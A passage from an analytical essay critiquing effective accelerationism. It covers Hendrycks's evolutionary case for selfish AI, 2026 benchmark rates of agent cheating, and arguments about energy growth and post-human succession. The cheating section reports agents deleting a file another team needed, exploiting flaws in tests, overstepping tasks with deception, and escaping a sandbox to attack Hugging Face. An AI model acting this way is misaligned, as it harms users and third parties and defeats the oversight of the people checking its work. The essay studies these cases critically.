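### Wolves, dogs and AI agents

Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection will hold because AI agents will differ, developers will build new ones from old ones, and some will spread faster than others. He even cites Fisher's theorem as a reason to expect that a varied population of AIs will adapt well.

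He then argues that competition will favour agents that increase their own influence at the expense of people. He calls such behaviour selfish, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples compares an agent told "don't break the law" with a rival told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options and will sometimes do better, so firms that use it gain an advantage over competitors. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but to save money, they stop after months without a mistake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the case of AIs that help build more intelligent successors that people understand less well.

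When Fridman put Hendrycks's argument to him, Verdon replied that people already select AI models, much as they once turned wolves into dogs, because companies run the models that customers find useful. He also doubted that AI alone would beat humans and AI working together.

Selection did produce dogs that suit people, but breeders could see which dogs bit. Hendrycks points out that an AI product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful, and buyers who can't tell the difference will reward both. Breeders also stayed in charge for thousands of years, whereas he expects AIs eventually to design other AIs, with many AI generations passing in one human generation. He accepts that people may at first add useful variety to teams of humans and AIs, but once AIs are better at every kind of thinking, he says, adding humans would be like adding toddlers to a jury.

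Hendrycks's conclusion is not inevitable either. He presents his scenario as speculative and allows that careful design, regulation and cooperation between institutions could change what selection favours. The two men mostly agree about the present, when human customers decide which models spread. They disagree about whether customers can recognise a bad model and how long customers will keep making the choice.

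### Cheating rates in 2026

Some recent evidence bears on whether markets select reliable AI. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

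OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent, down from 14.1 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the high end, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

This partly supports Verdon's position. Several leading developers have reduced cheating to a low level, and Gray Swan, an independent tester, also sells private evaluations to AI companies, much as he predicted. But large companies have also released models that cheat in more than half of runs. The four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, so the models Verdon relies on to keep the leading developers in check were considerably less reliable than the best private ones.

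The tracker can't show why the rates differ. Customers may have demanded honest agents, or developers may have worried about cheating for their own reasons. CyberScoop, reporting on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability and that researchers blamed training methods. That suggests developers can reduce cheating if they have a reason to. Testing Verdon's prediction would require comparing the rates with sales over several years to see whether buyers abandon the models that cheat.

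Buyers may struggle to notice when an AI agent appears more useful than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the research group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some deception. The list doesn't show how often this happens, but in these cases an agent appeared more useful than it was, or tried to.

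Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose the product. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by buying a different model, so any pressure on OpenAI to prevent a repeat would have to come from liability, regulation or concern for its reputation.

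## Why growth in energy use is said to be good

Someone could accept every factual claim so far and still ask why people should help the process along. Verdon moves from what tends to happen to what people should do, both when he appeals to the "will of the universe" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and when he simply calls the process good on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### From "is" to "ought"

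No statement of fact alone entails what anyone should do. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap, which goes back to David Hume in 1740. For example, the fact that a mushroom is poisonous implies that you shouldn't eat it only if you also assume that you shouldn't poison yourself. People usually leave that assumption unstated because it is so obvious.

Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, accuses Verdon of an elementary fallacy, treating what is the case as what ought to be the case. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, made the same charge when he debated Verdon in ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). Verdon said that people like friendship because evolution built the liking into them, and Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing "is" and "ought". The LessWrong post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor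 Leahy debate* rightly defends Verdon on this point, because explaining where a value comes from is different from claiming that its origin justifies it.

An argument with an unstated premise can still be good if the premise is true. Verdon's texts suggest five candidates for that premise, some of which depend on thermodynamics more than others.

### Gratitude and survival

Verdon told Fridman that we "kind of have a responsibility" to extend life beyond the Earth, because dissipative adaptation brought us here. This argument would need the premise that we ought to continue whatever produced us. Almost nobody accepts this in other cases. Many people exist only because a war drove their grandparents to the same town, but that gives them no duty to start more wars. We can owe something to our parents because they made sacrifices and have interests of their own, neither of which is true of a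 physical process.

This reason does need the thermodynamics, which identifies the process we are supposed to continue. If the credit belongs to natural selection instead, we would be indebted to a process that worked largely through hunger, disease and early death, and that medicine exists to interrupt.

Verdon also argued that we must expand civilisation to preserve it, because "the options are to grow or die". He repeated the argument in 2026, this time as "accelerate or die", in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. The argument assumes that survival is good, which most people would grant. Its weak part is the factual claim that survival requires growth. A living thing needs a supply of free energy, but the supply doesn't have to grow. An adult human runs on about 100 watts for decades. A commenter under *On the debate between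 Jezos and Leahy*, another LessWrong post, compares the pursuit of growth to cancer, which tends to kill its host.

The argument is stronger when it is based on competition. Hsu asked Verdon to imagine a world in which one region slows AI down and another doesn't, and Verdon agreed that the slower one would fade out. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics and economics. It gives each country a reason to keep up with its rivals and all of them a reason to seek an agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Verdon replied that China and the United States would cheat on any pause, and that enforcing one would take a world government able to police every basement. Those are serious objections to a pause, but they don't depend on the Crooks relation.

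### Physics as the only guide

Verdon refuses to estimate p(doom), the probability that AI will kill most or all of humanity. Besides appealing to chaos, he told Fridman that a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, and that people evolved to dwell on the frightening ones. He added that anyone who could forecast that well would be rich from trading shares. He concluded that physics is the only guide left and that we should maximise our "mutual information with the future". Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, so he wants the future to carry as many traces of us as possible.

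He doesn't always keep to this refusal. Truthdig quotes him putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", and he told Fridman that tyranny through concentrated AI power was much more likely than anything resembling the *Terminator* films. Not knowing the risk is also a reason to slow down rather than go ahead, as it is for a driver who can't tell whether the brakes work.

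This reason depends on thermodynamics more than any of the others, and it would fail even if the physics gave a reliable forecast, because people don't have to support an outcome just because it is likely. A citizen who learns that a dictator will probably win a war has no duty to join the dictator's side. Many people want to leave traces in the future, but someone could reasonably prefer to leave fewer in a kinder world.

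### Future people and consciousness

When Fridman raised the unintended harm that AI might do, Verdon replied that growth would let civilisation support many more people, and that he felt a "responsibility to the future humans we could carry". This ethical premise doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and many of his opponents share it. Torres quotes the effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill, who holds that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Philosophers disagree about whether we can owe anything to people who may never exist.

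Even if we can, the premise favours caution at least as much as speed. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. Delaying its expansion by ten years would lose one part in 100 million of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2003. The argument fails if the delay becomes permanent, and Verdon treated it as permanent, describing the choice as developing AI or accepting "a hard cutoff". When Fridman asked about a middle course, Verdon answered that the market would supply the caution.

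Verdon's best reason is that life and consciousness are precious and must spread to last. He told Fridman that because we cherish "this beautiful state of matter", we should expand it, and the 2022 post adds that most free energy lies beyond the solar system. Valuing life and consciousness is ordinary, and physics supports the claim that they must spread, because the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. But this is textbook science that would hold even if dissipative adaptation were false. It gives us a reason to settle other worlds sometime before then, which falls far short of a reason to oppose AI regulation in 2023.

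The same premise gives people a reason to be careful with powerful technology. Torres quotes e/acc writers acknowledging that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our part of the universe. Verdon also told Manifold that the living state of matter is "extremely rare", which is odd if the universe exponentially favours it.

### The Kardashev scale

Verdon's practical goal is to climb the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. As Verdon defines it, a Type I civilisation produces as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, a Type II civilisation harnesses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation harnesses that of a galaxy.

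The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc with the planet's own radius, 6.37 million metres. Each square metre of that disc receives about 1,361 watts, so Type I is

1,361 × π × (6.37 × 10⁶)² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's lower figure of 1.2 × 10¹³ watts. Reaching Type I therefore means multiplying energy use by about 8,500, or by 14,000 on Ord's figure. The Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, is two billion times the Type I level.

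Heat would become a problem long before Type II. The "What the F* is e/acc?" post says harnessing more energy "almost certainly means nuclear fission" in the short term. If nuclear power on the ground supplied all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, the Earth would have to radiate about 2.4 times as much heat as it does now. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the planet would warm by more than 60°C. Solar panels would avoid most of this warming, but they would have to capture the sunlight that now falls on every field and ocean. Verdon's answer is to move much of the computing into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites orbiting the Sun to collect its energy.

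Growth would eventually have to slow even in space. If energy use rose by 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach Type I in about 460 years and Type III in less than 3,000. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of it in that time. Verdon accepts that the speed of light limits growth, but if civilisations really had to grow or die, this limit would mean that all of them eventually die.

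### Energy as a measure of progress

Verdon prefers measuring energy to measuring GDP or pleasure. He told Fridman that GDP is a poor guide because the value of money shifts. He said effective altruists count "hedons", or units of pleasure, which leads them to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp and would favour a world of people wired up to feel good all day. He called energy an objective quantity that "cannot be gamed". On Manifold he added that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of how likely we are to survive, and that measuring survival directly makes more sense.

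Some of this is fair. Nobody can measure pleasure with an instrument, and a heroin user may feel wonderful while dying. But many effective altruists are not hedonists, as Verdon partly conceded to Hsu, and economists routinely adjust GDP for inflation. Pain also matters when it no longer serves as a warning, as it does for a dying patient who needs morphine.

Although readings of energy use are hard to fake, a country can easily raise its energy use without doing any good. If a government built a hundred nuclear power stations in a desert to run heaters in the open air, the country would move up the Kardashev scale, but nobody would be better off. Insulating every house instead would make people warmer but move the country down the scale. The heaters would also turn free energy into entropy very thoroughly, although black holes, the largest stores of entropy, would do so even more thoroughly.

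Verdon's later definitions address the problem of the heaters. On Manifold he counted the free energy that goes towards the "sustenance and growth" of civilisation, but someone has to judge which uses qualify, because a meter can't. He also multiplied a civilisation's wattage by its intelligence per watt and called the resulting total intelligence "the ultimate good". This measure penalises waste, and it suits his company, since he hopes for a 10,000-fold gain in intelligence per watt. But intelligence is at least as hard to measure as pleasure. In the same interview he noted that a human brain runs on 20 watts and guessed that a leading AI model needs about a megawatt. By energy use alone, that model would count the same as 50,000 brains.

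In the 2022 post, Verdon and Bayeslord make a similar switch, from entropy to utility. Near the start, they write that matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, in the passage on the will of the universe, they write that civilisations convert it "to utility". England's equation includes a term for entropy but not for utility, so Verdon and Bayeslord added the part that makes growth sound worthwhile.

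Verdon seems to accept that energy is not all that matters. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, which is critical of him, says he briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values, though he kept moving between modest claims and much stronger ones. If he values other things, energy is a stand-in for them, and it can be a bad one, since a mosquito net over a bed uses no energy and can save a child's life. Mother Jones quotes a Beff Jezos post that calls giving to charity "a waste" because a charity does not grow like a corporation. The magazine objects that people could already build a better world with existing tools, for example by reducing child and maternal mortality.

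### If growth is inevitable, why campaign?

Verdon told Manifold that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody has the power to stop it, yet he has spent years campaigning against people who might stop it. If physics guarantees this progress, he doesn't need to campaign or fear regulators.

One of his answers is that the tendency is statistical. He told Fridman that civilisation is not "on stiff rails", so people can still spoil a future that is likely to be good. This removes the contradiction, but it makes physics a poorer guide to the future. The odds against heat flowing back into a mug of coffee are so lopsided that no campaign could shift them. If a few regulators could halt the growth of civilisation and a few thousand tweets could save it, the odds of growth must be far more even.

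His other answer is hyperstition, the idea that expecting a future helps bring it about. He argues that people who expect a better future start companies and build it, and that obsessing over disaster makes it more likely. On Manifold, he blamed this obsession for some of the AI industry's troubles. He thinks a lab that trains a model with cyberweapons in mind is likely to end up with cyberweapons.

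Expectations sometimes fulfil themselves. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and investors pay for a chip factory only if they expect someone to buy the chips. But fear can also prevent what people fear. Programmers who worried about the year 2000 bug spent years fixing it, and few important systems failed. Verdon agreed with Fridman that "anxiety is good" as motivation to work. Optimism adopted for its effects is also weak evidence about the future, because Verdon would have the same reason to sound hopeful if the future looked bleak.

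He made a more moderate case when he told Fridman that systems work best "at the edge of criticality between order and chaos". The comparison has some basis in physics. At a fixed temperature and volume, matter settles into the state with the lowest energy minus temperature times entropy. This favours low-energy ice in the cold and higher-entropy liquid water in the warmth. But nothing in the physics makes the melting point a better temperature than any other. And if the optimum lies in the middle, people should accelerate only while society is too constrained, which they can't determine from thermodynamics.

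### Whose growth counts?

The growth that Verdon and Bayeslord want need not be human. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. They compare attachment to the human form with geocentrism, the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. They also argue that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their successors.

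This leaves out how the succession happened. Most of our ancestors lived out their lives and had children who differed slightly from them. The Neanderthals had more to fear, since they disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. AI could succeed us in either of these ways.

Replacement would be worst if the successors felt nothing. Torres quotes Bostrom's view that it would be an existential catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced biological intelligence. Verdon and Bayeslord call such minds "zombies" and say there is no need to worry, because conscious minds will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They offer little support for this except the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for two decades, yet few people think the programs feel anything.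 If experience uses energy without adding ability, competition should eliminate it. Giulio Prisco, in his sympathetic Turing Church piece, agrees that we should align with the will of the universe, but thinks we will need new physics to understand how consciousness arises. If he is right, we can't use today's physics to show that conscious minds will outcompete others.

Verdon's stated aims include spreading consciousness, so Torres's description of e/acc as wanting to maximise energy consumption is too simple. Torres quotes Verdon as wanting "to spread the light of consciousness to the stars" and, with a colleague, calling the loss of consciousness the worst possible outcome. If he values consciousness, he could not be content with a galaxy of unconscious machines, as someone who cared only about energy could be. The zombie claim, the 2022 post's assurance that this won't happen, therefore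 matters much more to his case, but the post gives it only one sentence.

By December 2023 Verdon thought the most likely future was one in which humans augment themselves with AI, as they already do with phones, and live alongside non-biological AIs. On Manifold he also included people who use AI to redesign their own genes. He expected people who stayed unchanged to die out gradually, and said he was "at peace" with all these paths. He is just as calm about his own death, and told Fridman he is not "an optimum that needs to stick around forever". Other people have not agreed to be replaced, even if he accepts it for himself.
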